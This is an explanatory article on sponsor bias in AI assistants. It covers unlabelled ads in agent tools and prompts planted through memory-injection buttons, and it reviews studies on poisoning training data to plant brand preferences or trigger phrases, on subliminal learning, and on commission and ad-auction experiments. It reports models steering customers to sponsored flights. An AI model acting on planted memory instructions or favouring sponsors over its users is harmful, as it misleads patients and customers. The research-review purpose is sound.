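The small penalty for a "Sponsored" label protects users only if the label is there, and most of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues found in agents' tools had none. Of 6,499 ads, 42.2% neither named the advertiser, explained why they appeared, stated the commercial relationship nor stood apart from ordinary results. In addition, 64.9% of the links hid their destination, often behind a redirect on the tool operator's own website.

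Most of these ads may not distort the choice of products much. Among those whose type the researchers could establish, 2,954 were affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission if the user buys something, and only 197 were sponsored items the operator had added. An affiliate link can be attached to a result that the tool would have returned anyway. An added item changes what the agent reads and can take one of the top positions that matter so much in the experiments. But a commission also gives the operator a reason to return products that pay one, and a census of tool responses can't show how often that happens.

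### Recommendations planted in memory

Many assistants now store facts and preferences from one conversation and add them to the context of later ones. A sponsor that gets a sentence into this memory no longer needs the search system to find its page each time.

Companies are already trying to shift AI recommendations. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies when they reviewed links in 60 days of email traffic. All 31 were real businesses, not criminal groups. They came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products.

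The usual method was a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained the summary request the user expected, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive versions added whole passages of marketing copy. Promoters of free software for making these buttons describe it as a way to increase a site's visibility in AI answers.

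Microsoft counted attempts, so its report doesn't show how many succeeded or how far they shifted any recommendation. The results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft says it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot after adding protections. Microsoft sells both an assistant and security software, so it has an interest in reporting the threat and in saying it has dealt with the problem.

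A planted memory would be harder to notice than a biased web page. The answer might cite no source from the sponsor, and the assistant could mistake the instruction for the user's own preference, which it would normally give more weight than text from a website. The patient with two blood-pressure drugs might have clicked a button on a health site weeks earlier and forgotten it. Most assistants let users view and delete stored memories, so the patient could find the instruction if they thought to check.

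## Can a small amount of sponsor-written training data create a lasting preference?

A small research model can develop a preference for one company over another when planted text makes up a thousandth of its training data or less. It is less clear whether the preference lasts, because it survived later training in one of the two closest experiments but mostly disappeared in the other. Both experiments used one-sided claims that the researchers made up, so neither shows what truthful marketing would do.

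### How an example changes later answers

The model's error in predicting one token of its training text is

$$L(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The error is small if the model gave the actual next token a high probability. The training software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on.

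Suppose a page says that doctors prefer drug A for high blood pressure. Training on that page adjusts the model's weights so that "A" becomes slightly more probable after those words. The model uses the same weights to answer a patient's question about blood-pressure drugs, so "A" can become more probable there too. One page has a tiny effect, but a hundred pages favouring A push the weights in a consistent direction, while pages favouring its rival push them the other way.

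A paired test is much harder to run on training data than on the context. A page's influence is mixed with the influence of everything else the model learned from, and the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without that page. Few people outside the developer have the data or the computers to do that. Auditors can question a model to look for hidden preferences, but finding one doesn't show that a sponsor caused it.

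### Three stages of training

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages, and sponsor text could enter at any of them. The routes in the last column are hypothetical.

| Stage | What the model learns from | How sponsor text could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A huge body of text, mostly from the web | A company publishes pages about its drug, or a newspaper licenses an archive that includes sponsored articles |
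| Supervised fine-tuning | Example questions with good answers | A drug maker donates a set of answers about blood pressure to a hospital that is building a chatbot |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, with one marked as better | A vendor supplies the pairs, or the person or model marking them favours its product |

Publishing a page doesn't guarantee that a developer will train on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments that outsiders post on other people's web pages. They used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and simulated the comments without posting any. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the simulated comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages carrying them then passed the filters for language and quality:

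$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Someone who tried to comment on every page would therefore get text into the training data on about 0.13% of them. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large open dataset. A company publishing on its own site doesn't need a comment section, but its pages still have to pass the filters.

Automated display ads are unlikely to get into the training data, because their content doesn't appear in the plain text that developers extract from a page. A banner for a drug on a newspaper's website would therefore probably not affect the model, but a sponsored article on the same site could.

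### Planted preferences between companies

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They planted short conversations in 0.1% of that text. In these conversations, a user asked which of two competing products was better in some respect, and the assistant always favoured the same one, such as HP printers over Epson. The researchers randomly chose which product to favour in each of 50 pairs.

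Zhang and colleagues then put the models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on ordinary data. On new questions about the same products, the models still favoured the planted choice more often than models trained without the planted text. Unlike many attacks on training data, this one needed no secret phrase in the question, so it could affect any user who asked for a comparison. The researchers did not test product preferences at lower doses.

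Graf and colleagues tested this on smaller models, using three pairs of companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. One of the texts they planted in the training data stated that studies show milder side effects from Pfizer's vaccine than from Moderna's. They gave each model new pairs of sentences that differed only in which company they favoured, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the sentence favouring the same company as the planted text. The table shows the increase in percentage points over a model of the same size trained without planted text, first after pretraining and then after fine-tuning on clean data.

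| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% of training tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

Planted text clearly shifted every model at the two higher doses, but fine-tuning removed most of the shift in the two largest models. With only three pairs of companies, the remaining 1 to 3 points could easily be due to chance.

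The amount of planted text doesn't explain why the preferences lasted in Zhang and colleagues' study but not in Graf and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues planted roughly one or two million tokens per comparison. Graf and colleagues' largest model trained on about 52 million tokens favouring a single company, the highest amount they tested, and still lost most of the preference. The two teams used different data for the later training, and only Zhang and colleagues added preference training, so the later stages may matter more than the amount of planted text.

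Both studies also relied heavily on repetition. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so their highest dose must have repeated each text more than 20,000 times. A real marketing campaign would have more variety and much less repetition, and it's not obvious which approach would have more effect. Both studies also tested direct comparisons between two named companies. A patient who asks an open question about blood pressure might never trigger the planted preference.

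### Number of documents or share of the data?

If a sponsor's influence depends on its share of the training data, large models are hard to influence. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, even 0.1% is a billion tokens, or roughly 750,000 web pages of 1,000 words each, and no company writes that much about one drug.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 planted documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

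This doesn't mean that 250 web pages can make a model prefer a drug, because a sponsor's pages have to compete with everything else that people have written about the drug and its rivals, while a trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. A similar amount, about 520,000 tokens, shifted Graf and colleagues' largest model by 11 points before fine-tuning and 2 points after it.

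Graf and colleagues' results suggest that the absolute amount of planted text also matters for preferences. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same share, a larger model trained on more planted text. The next table compares the shifts before fine-tuning in models that trained on similar amounts of planted text at very different shares.

| Planted tokens | Smaller model, larger share | Larger model, smaller share |
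|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 9.5 points (65 million parameters, 0.01%) | 11.1 points (709 million, 0.001%) |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 16.0 points (150 million, 0.01%) | 11.2 points (1.3 billion, 0.001%) |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 18.6 points (65 million, 0.1%) | 17.6 points (709 million, 0.01%) |
| 5 to 6 million | 20.1 points (150 million, 0.1%) | 18.7 points (1.3 billion, 0.01%) |

In three of the four rows, a tenfold difference in share changes the result by less than 2 points. This is a rough comparison of small models, but it fits Souly and colleagues' finding. If that finding held for commercial models, a drug company would need hundreds or thousands of pages, which it could easily write. The preference would still have to survive later training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the fault they planted does, though they found that more pretraining on clean text weakened a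 similar one.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025), replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. In one test, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, 2,000 false vaccine articles that cost $5 to generate raised harmful content by 4.8%. The poisoned models still scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on those would not have noticed the problem.

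These models learned false statements, which is different from learning to prefer one of two good drugs. But the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives a reason to think drug preferences could be easy to shift. Of the medical terms counted in the training data, terms related to blood pressure were among the most common, and names of specific medicines were among the rarest. A company's pages could therefore make up a negligible share of the dataset but a large share of its text about one drug.

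### Fine-tuning on a vendor's examples

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining data, so a vendor can supply a meaningful part of one. An early experiment with brands, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), altered between 1% and 10% of the answers in a set of 52,000 examples to mention McDonald's. The fine-tuned models then mentioned McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions, and did so more often when a larger share of the examples had been altered. One model listed McDonald's first among Sweden's most famous companies.

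The study counted mentions, which aren't always favourable. One answer gave "McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain" as an example of an unpopular opinion. An invented brand name had a larger effect than the real ones, perhaps because the models had learned nothing else about it. All the models are now very old, and the newest, Llama-2-7B, was the most resistant when 5% or less of the training data was altered.

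Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data, even when the ordinary examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. If preferences work the same way, a hospital couldn't dilute a drug maker's 500 donated answers by adding thousands on other subjects. Adding answers that recommend the rival drug where it suits the patient would probably help more, because training on them would adjust the same weights in the opposite direction.

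Larger models seem more vulnerable at this stage. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from fewer planted examples. In Graf and colleagues' study, by contrast, the larger models kept less of the planted preference. One explanation for both results is that larger models learn faster from whatever data comes last, which was clean data in Graf and colleagues' study.

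A donated fine-tuning set is probably more effective than web pages at creating a lasting preference, because less training follows it. It is also easier to check, since a hospital can read 500 answers and ask who wrote them, but no developer can do that for the whole web.

### Preferences from the marking of answers

In preference training, a model learns which of two answers is better. *PoisonBench* (2024) altered a small share of these answer pairs and found a log-linear relation between the share altered and the effect, so even a small share could noticeably change a model's behaviour.

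This stage can also change brand recommendations when nobody has planted anything. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The models most often named Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but most often chose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common answer changed for 26 of the 42 kinds, usually from the market leader to a more specialist brand.

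Parikh then studied three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Preference training raised the probability of the recommended brand over the market leader by 11 to 24 points, yet the training data for that stage contained almost no brand advice. In 260,000 pairs from one model's data, the better answer to a question seeking brand advice named the recommended brand three times.

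The preference may come from the models that graded the answers. GPT-4o graded them for one of the three open models, and preference training moved that model's choices 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval: 2 to 14). If the preference does come from the grader, a bias in one widely used grader could spread to many other models through data that never mention the product. Parikh can't establish this, partly because the study had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that graded the answers.

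The results mean that a sponsor who publishes a lot of text could make its brand the first one a model names without making it the one the model recommends. They also suggest that training matters even for chatbots that can search the web. When Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 a search tool, the model answered all 42 brand questions without searching. The questions were very short, though, and assistants in other tests searched for most commercial questions.

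Developers have a commercial interest too, and they control every stage of training. Parikh found that Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, while other companies' models named it in 15%. Training the models to identify themselves as Claude may be enough to explain this. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did, so models don't seem to favour their developers' products in general.

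### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a preference through data that contain no reference to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference, for example by telling it in a system prompt that it loved owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. In the owl example, the student then named owls as its favourite animal more often.

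van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per teacher and added politicians. After training on ordinary lists, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers. After training on lists from a teacher primed to favour him, it named him in about 78%. A simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish a primed teacher's lists from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where 0.50 is chance.

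The effect is inconsistent. It was smaller in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on lists from teacher models that favoured those animals.

In the original experiments, the teacher and the student started as copies of the same base model. Cloud and colleagues argue that when the two share starting weights, imitating the teacher moves the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's, even when the text is about something else. The same change to a different model's weights would have a different effect, and in their tests, transfer between models with different starting weights failed.

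Later work found that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models and counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every student in the comparison group. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% did, with a median gain of 35.3 points, compared with 19% and a median gain of 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data.

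The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Tang, Anand and Paulo also found the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

Preference training may pass on a trait even between models that don't share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that researchers can teach a model a trait by selecting pairs of answers that look unrelated to it, and describes the effect as carrying over to different models. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found only weak effects in a small open model when the preference labels alone carried the signal.

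These studies mostly tested preferences for things like animals and politicians, so their relevance to sponsors is speculative. Suppose a drug maker adapts an open-weight model to promote its blood-pressure drug, then donates thousands of the adapted model's answers about booking appointments. A hospital uses those answers to fine-tune its own copy of the original model. The hospital's staff could read every answer and find no mention of the drug, yet their chatbot could still come to prefer it, even if nobody at the drug maker intended this.

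### What if everything in the text is true?

No study appears to have measured how a model's preference changes with the amount of factually true, sponsor-written training data. Graf and colleagues come closest by testing three amounts, but their texts bluntly assert that one company is better.

True text may well have less effect than false text. A sponsor writing honestly about one of two equally good drugs can't say that it works better, so the model gets fewer direct comparisons to learn from. But true text is also harder to guard against. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of harmful content by checking models' answers against a database of medical knowledge, but that check gives no grounds for flagging an answer that is accurate and one-sided. Other websites are also more likely to repeat a true claim, which puts more copies of it in the training data at no cost to the sponsor.

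With ordinary training data, the balance between favourable and unfavourable examples may matter more than the number of examples. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) studied a model trained on 700,000 examples to judge how relevant ads were, which favoured one retailer. Randomly removing half of that retailer's examples made no meaningful difference, but removing half of only the favourable ones reduced the preference. By analogy, a hospital worried about a drug maker's donated answers should check how often they favour the drug, as well as how many there are.

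Researchers could fill this gap at moderate cost by measuring how the number of training pages about a drug affects a small model's preference for it. They could write accurate pages about two equally suitable drugs, vary how many describe each one, and test the model after every stage of training. Graf and colleagues pretrained their largest model in about nine hours on four computing nodes. Commercial models are far larger and go through much more training after pretraining, so only their developers could run the same test on them.

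## Does more sponsor input produce more bias?

More sponsor input sometimes produces more bias, depending on what the sponsor increases. Telling a model that its operator will earn a larger commission makes little difference. Stronger requests, more marketing text and more training data often increase bias, although the effect can level off or reverse.

### Four kinds of dose

A sponsor can pay more, make a stronger request in the system prompt, put more text in the context, or add more training data. Researchers can measure payment in dollars, text by the number of ads or pages, and training data in tokens or as a share of the total. The strength of a request has no natural unit, so they can only rank requests, for example from "mention this airline" to "always recommend this airline".

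Unlike the other three, money can affect an answer only if someone writes the amount into the prompt or spends the money on something that reaches the model, such as a web page or training examples. Doubling a sponsor's budget could therefore have a large effect or none.

The recommendation rate can respond to a growing dose in several ways. These invented rates show four of them.

| Shape of the response | No ads | 1 ad | 2 ads | 4 ads |
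|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: each ad adds the same amount | 40% | 45% | 50% | 60% |
| Threshold: nothing changes until there are enough ads | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Saturating: the first ad has most of the effect | 40% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Flat: ads have no effect | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A study that compared only no ads with four ads would find rates of 40% and 60% whether the response was linear, threshold or saturating. To tell these apart, the study needs at least two doses in between and many runs at each dose. Detecting a 10-point gap four times out of five requires about 400 runs per dose. A flat response is harder to establish because the study has to be large enough to rule out any increase that would matter. The rate can also rise and then fall if heavy advertising makes the text less convincing.

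### A larger commission barely matters

Wu and colleagues tested money directly in their flight experiment. They added a sentence to the system prompt saying that the booking company would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20% on sponsored tickets, and they varied the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

$$P = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right)$$

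$P$ is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight. The sponsored flight costs $c_s$, the cheaper one costs $c_n$, the customer has wealth $w$, and the commission rate is $r$. The fraction is the share of their wealth that the customer loses by taking the sponsored flight, and $r c_s$ is the company's gain in dollars. If the flights cost $600 and $1,350, a customer who has $5,000 loses 15% of it, while the company gains $13.50 at a 1% commission and $270 at 20%.

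The parameter $\alpha$ is the model's general leaning towards the sponsored flight, $\beta$ is the weight it gives to the customer's loss, and $\gamma$ is the weight it gives to the commission. The sum in brackets is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts it to a probability. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, and positive values mean more than 50%.

If a larger commission produced more bias, $\gamma$ would be clearly positive. Fitting the formula to each model with and without reasoning gave 41 values of $\gamma$, of which 28 were positive, 3 were zero and 10 were negative. A negative value means the model recommended the sponsored flight less often when the commission was higher. One value, 229 for Grok-3 without reasoning, is meaningless because that model chose the sponsored flight almost every time, leaving almost no variation to fit.

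The positive values of $\gamma$ are mostly small. Wu and colleagues rescaled the commission so that $\gamma$ is the effect of a typical-sized change, and going from 1% to 20% is about 2.4 such changes. The median $\gamma$ with reasoning was 0.07. At that value, a model that recommends the sponsored flight half the time at a 1% commission would recommend it about 54% of the time at 20%. GPT-5.1 had the largest value with reasoning, 0.35, which would raise the rate to about 70%. The paper gives no margins of error for $\gamma$, so even the larger values could partly be noise.

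Wu and colleagues suggest that some models already favoured the sponsor so often that the rate could not rise much. *Just Ask for a Table* provides a way to check this because it tested GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 times on each combination of three commissions and four levels of wealth.

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
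| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

According to the paper, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 points. The changes in the published rates are even smaller, at −5, 0, +4 and −3 points across the four columns. They average −1 point, with a 95% interval of roughly −6 to +4. A ceiling can't explain the small changes, because rates of 15% and 71% had plenty of room to rise.

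By contrast, raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 raised the rate by 78 to 80 points. Most of that increase came between $500 and $5,000, the range in which the customer becomes able to afford the sponsored flight. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a very old model, but the comparison shows that a number in the prompt can change the rate a lot when it affects which flight suits the customer.

In these experiments, stating a larger reward for the operator added little once the operator had asked the model to favour the sponsor. Every trial included that request, so the results don't show that sponsorship has no effect.

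### Two readings of the same number

The two papers' values of $\alpha$ for GPT-3.5, 0.86 and 0.81, are in different units, so their closeness doesn't show that the papers agree. Wu and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as log-odds, but the values in their main results run from 0 to 1 and nearly match an appendix table labelled as probabilities.

The printed $\alpha$ values must be probabilities rather than log-odds. Claude 4.5 Opus with extended thinking never recommended the sponsored flight, and its $\alpha$ is 0.00. As log-odds, 0 would mean that it chose the sponsored flight half the time. The appendix also reports that the formula predicted Claude's choices perfectly, which would be impossible if the formula gave the sponsored flight a 50% chance each time.

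The 0.81 in *Just Ask for a Table* is in log-odds, since combining it with that paper's other coefficients reproduces the average rate in the table above, about 64%. That equals a probability of 69%, so the two studies' figures for GPT-3.5 differ by about 17 points, not the four or five that the replication reports. The replication's mistake doesn't affect the finding on commissions.

### An offered reward can backfire

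A commission goes to the operator. A reward for the person the model works for is more like a gift to a doctor, and *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested one. Nine models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude, acted for an accountant checking a company's books. Each model estimated what a figure should be. Then the accountant's boss, a colleague or the client's finance chief disagreed without giving evidence.

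In some versions, the boss added that the accountant had a good chance of promotion if the job went well, or the finance chief hinted at a job with the client. Other versions added a harmless sentence about a meeting room or an office move, to check that extra text alone didn't matter. The models gave way less often when the message contained a career reward, and most reported the matter to someone more senior. Nearly all reported it when the client made the offer, but only some did when the boss made it.

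In most studies of human auditors that Wang reviews, such incentives push judgements towards the client. Wang doesn't explain why the models responded differently. Ethics codes for accountants treat these offers as a threat to independence, so training text probably links them with misconduct. The experiment compared one size of reward with none, so a subtler or larger offer might have a different effect.

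### Stronger requests and more text

Changing what a prompt asks for has a clearer effect than changing the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* expanded GPT-4o's usual sponsorship prompt with instructions about whose interests to serve. The model recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time when told to act only for the customer, 35% when told to weigh both sides equally, 45% with no added instruction and 47% when told to act only for the company. Telling the model to act only for the company added only two percentage points, which suggests that the usual prompt's mild request to favour sponsors had already produced most of the effect that a stronger request could.

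Other models didn't follow this order. In Wu and colleagues' version of the test, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, even when told to serve only the customer. For Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell sharply whichever side the instruction favoured. An operator therefore can't assume that a stronger request will increase bias or that a request for fairness will reduce it.

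The strength of a request can also change how a model describes products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* compared three chatbots: one that only placed sponsored books among its suggestions, one told to persuade subtly, and one told to persuade outright. The table shows the gap between sponsored and other books in percentage points.

| What the chatbot did | Placement only | Subtle persuasion | Full persuasion |
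|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored the description to the reader, more often for sponsored books | About 0 | 33 | 65 |
| Added caveats or warnings, more often for other books | About 0 | 38 | 55 |
| Gave a flat description, more often for other books | About 0 | 8 | 42 |

All three kinds of favouritism increased as the request for persuasion became stronger. However, subtle persuasion may differ from full persuasion in kind as well as strength. The figures also cover only what the chatbot wrote and don't measure its effect on readers' choices.

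More marketing text doesn't always help the sponsor. Chu and Hou found that as claims of authority got stronger, the recommendation rate changed differently in each of three models, and in one it rose and then fell. Adding customer testimonials to the authority claims raised GPT-4o-mini's recommendation rate for an unknown brand from 69% to 91%, but lowered Claude Sonnet's from 55% to 21%.

Real differences between products had a near-threshold effect. Chu and Hou gave the unknown brand five levels of advantage in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. It won about 4% to 6% of the time with no advantage and 64% to 80% with the smallest one, and larger advantages added little. They estimate that a price cut of about 7% would let it win half the time. A sponsor might therefore gain more from a small discount than from a larger advertising budget, and the customer would benefit too.

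### Why close choices shift most

Even if an ad always has the same effect on the log-odds, its effect in percentage points depends on the baseline. The average drug ad in Omar and colleagues' experiment had an odds ratio of about 1.69. Suppose, for illustration, that every ad multiplies the odds by 1.69.

| Rate without ads | 1 ad | 2 ads | 4 ads | 8 ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 13% | 30% | 78% |
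| 50% | 63% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% | Almost 100% |

For the first row, odds of 5 to 95 are 0.053. Multiplying by 1.69 gives 0.089, which is a probability of about 8%. The first ad therefore adds 3 points at a baseline of 5%, 13 points at 50% and 2 points at 95%. In general, a small shift $\delta$ in the log-odds changes a probability $p$ by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

The product $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and falls to 0.0475 when $p$ is 5% or 95%. Sponsor text can therefore shift the answer most when two drugs suit a patient equally well.

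The table also shows that the same rule can produce differently shaped curves. The rate rises faster and faster from a baseline of 5%, levels off from 50% and looks almost flat from 95%. Two studies could therefore reach different conclusions about whether more ads produce more bias just because their questions had different baselines.

In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) deliberately studied close choices. One model wrote messages recommending holiday packages to a simulated traveller. To simulate the traveller's decision to accept or reject each package, a second model rated the message and a fixed rule combined the ratings with the package's value and price. In 143 cases near the point of acceptance, messages written to maximise commission raised acceptance by 7.7 points over plain factual ones when Qwen-14B rated them. With Llama-3.1-8B the increase was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

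Giving the message more weight in the rule raised the largest gap for Qwen to 10.5 points. For Llama, the gap disappeared at high weights because the traveller accepted every package, even after a factual message. *TourMart* varied how easily the traveller was swayed, not the size of the commission, so it can't show how bias changes as the commission grows. It does show that a paired test can miss an influence when the baseline acceptance rate is already close to 100%.

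Complete reversals don't fit the simple model. A finite odds ratio can't turn 0% into 100%, because zero odds multiplied by any number are still zero. The true baseline could be slightly above zero, but that rarely makes the results fit. In *CAVEAT*, a sponsored slot raised purchases of a worse product from 0 of 60 to 48 of 60. Sixty runs without a purchase are compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, but even going from 5% to 80% takes an odds ratio of 76, so a slot at the top of the page can multiply the odds by far more than 1.69.

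Shifts this large probably mean that the input changed how the model chose, for example by leading it to stop comparing products after the first few. They can also occur when software always picks the most likely answer. An average odds ratio hides these cases by combining them with many in which the choice barely changed.

### Auctions that sell influence over the answer

Some proposed advertising systems would let payment influence the answer by design. *Sponsored Question Answering* (Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024) describes a platform that writes an ordinary answer and blends it separately with each advertiser's ad. Advertisers bid to have their blended answer shown, and the platform picks the one with the highest sum of bid and usefulness to the user.

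Suppose the blended answer for drug A has a usefulness of 5 and its maker bids 3, while the answer for drug B has a usefulness of 2 and its maker bids 4. Drug A wins with a total of 8 to drug B's 6, despite the lower bid. Its maker pays 1, the smallest bid that would still have matched drug B's total. Raising a bid changes the answer only if it turns a losing bid into a winning one.

How strongly the ad affects the wording is a separate setting. In one version, the probability of each next token is

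$$\lambda\, p_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{ad}}$$

where $p_{\text{ordinary}}$ comes from the model that writes the ordinary answer, $p_{\text{ad}}$ from a model that writes the ad, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the ordinary answer. If the ordinary model gives the name of drug A a probability of 40% and the advertiser's model gives it 90%, the blend gives it 50% when the ad has a fifth of the weight and 65% when it has half. Mordo and colleagues suggest that the advertiser and the platform could negotiate $\lambda$, in which case the advertiser could pay for a steady increase in the probability of its own words.

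Qiu and Mei also list designs that hold an auction over each token or combine several advertisers' preferred wordings. If each advertiser's weight were its share of the total bids, for example, a company bidding $3 against a rival's $1 would have 75% of the weight. Doubling its bid to $6 would raise that only to 86%, so the effect of higher bids would level off.

In *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the platform sets a strength level for each advertiser, from exclusion to heavy promotion. In the paper's example, a diner asks for something spicy. At low strength, the answer names a Thai and a Sichuan restaurant. At high strength, it calls the Thai restaurant the best choice and warns the diner against skipping it.

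The platform chooses the promotion levels that maximise the combined value to advertisers and users, and charges each advertiser for the value that others lose because it takes part. An advertiser that values promotion more will tend to get a higher level, but not always the maximum, since pushy answers annoy users. How well this protects users depends on how well the platform measures their interests. Satisfaction can be a misleading measure, because although a diner notices a pushy answer, a patient may be satisfied with a polite recommendation of an overpriced drug.

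These remain proposals. According to Qiu and Mei, ChatGPT's auction also weighs bids by relevance, but only for the separate ad. A higher bid therefore improves the ad's chance of being seen without changing the recommendation.

### Where researchers have measured a curve

| Dose | Amounts compared | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission stated in the prompt | 1%, 10% and 20% | Flat in GPT-3.5 Turbo, weak and inconsistent in other models | *Just Ask for a Table*, Wu and colleagues |
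| Whose interests the prompt puts first | Four prompts | Rises, then levels off in GPT-4o | *Just Ask for a Table* |
| Strength of marketing claims | None and three strengths | A different curve in each of three models | Chu and Hou |
| Drug ads in the prompt | None or one | Up 12.6 points on average | Omar and colleagues |
| Sponsored slot on a shopping page | None or one | From 0 of 60 purchases to 48 of 60 | *CAVEAT* |
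| Repeated claims in retrieved text | Repeated or not | Can reverse a preference for credible sources | Schuster |
| One-sided text in pretraining | None and three shares | Rises, then levels off in larger models; later training removes most of it there | Graf and colleagues |
| Altered pairs in preference training | Several shares | Rises with the logarithm of the share | *PoisonBench* |

The relationship between the amount of input and bias has been measured best for training data, but only in small or old models and with text that researchers deliberately made one-sided or harmful. The evidence on drug ads is more recent and uses questions closer to what a patient would ask, but it compares only one ad with none. Nobody appears to have tested whether more ads for the same drug increase the bias.

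Omar and colleagues' design could answer this with few changes. Researchers could show each model zero, one, two, four and eight ads for the same drug, using cases in which the model, without ads, recommends the drug rarely, about half the time and almost always. They would also need versions with the same amount of neutral text about the drug, because eight ads make the prompt much longer and repeat the drug's name many times. A lunch and a fee worth 150 times as much had similar percentage effects on doctors' prescribing. If models behave the same way, limiting the number of ads in a prompt would do little to reduce bias unless all ads were removed.

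## How can sponsor bias be detected?

The most reliable way to detect sponsor bias is to ask a model the same questions with and without the sponsor input and compare its recommendations. Outsiders who can't remove the input have to use weaker comparisons. Nobody has a dependable way to find a bias hidden in a model's weights.

Checking answers for medical errors can miss sponsor bias, because the drug ads in Omar and colleagues' experiment mostly shifted choices among suitable treatments. Shryock quotes Omar's warning that the influence "could be easy to miss in typical research evaluations". Omar's team recommends that developers and health systems test their models with and without promotional content.

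### A paired test, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an ad for drug A biases a chatbot's advice about blood pressure. Each step below prevents a different false conclusion.

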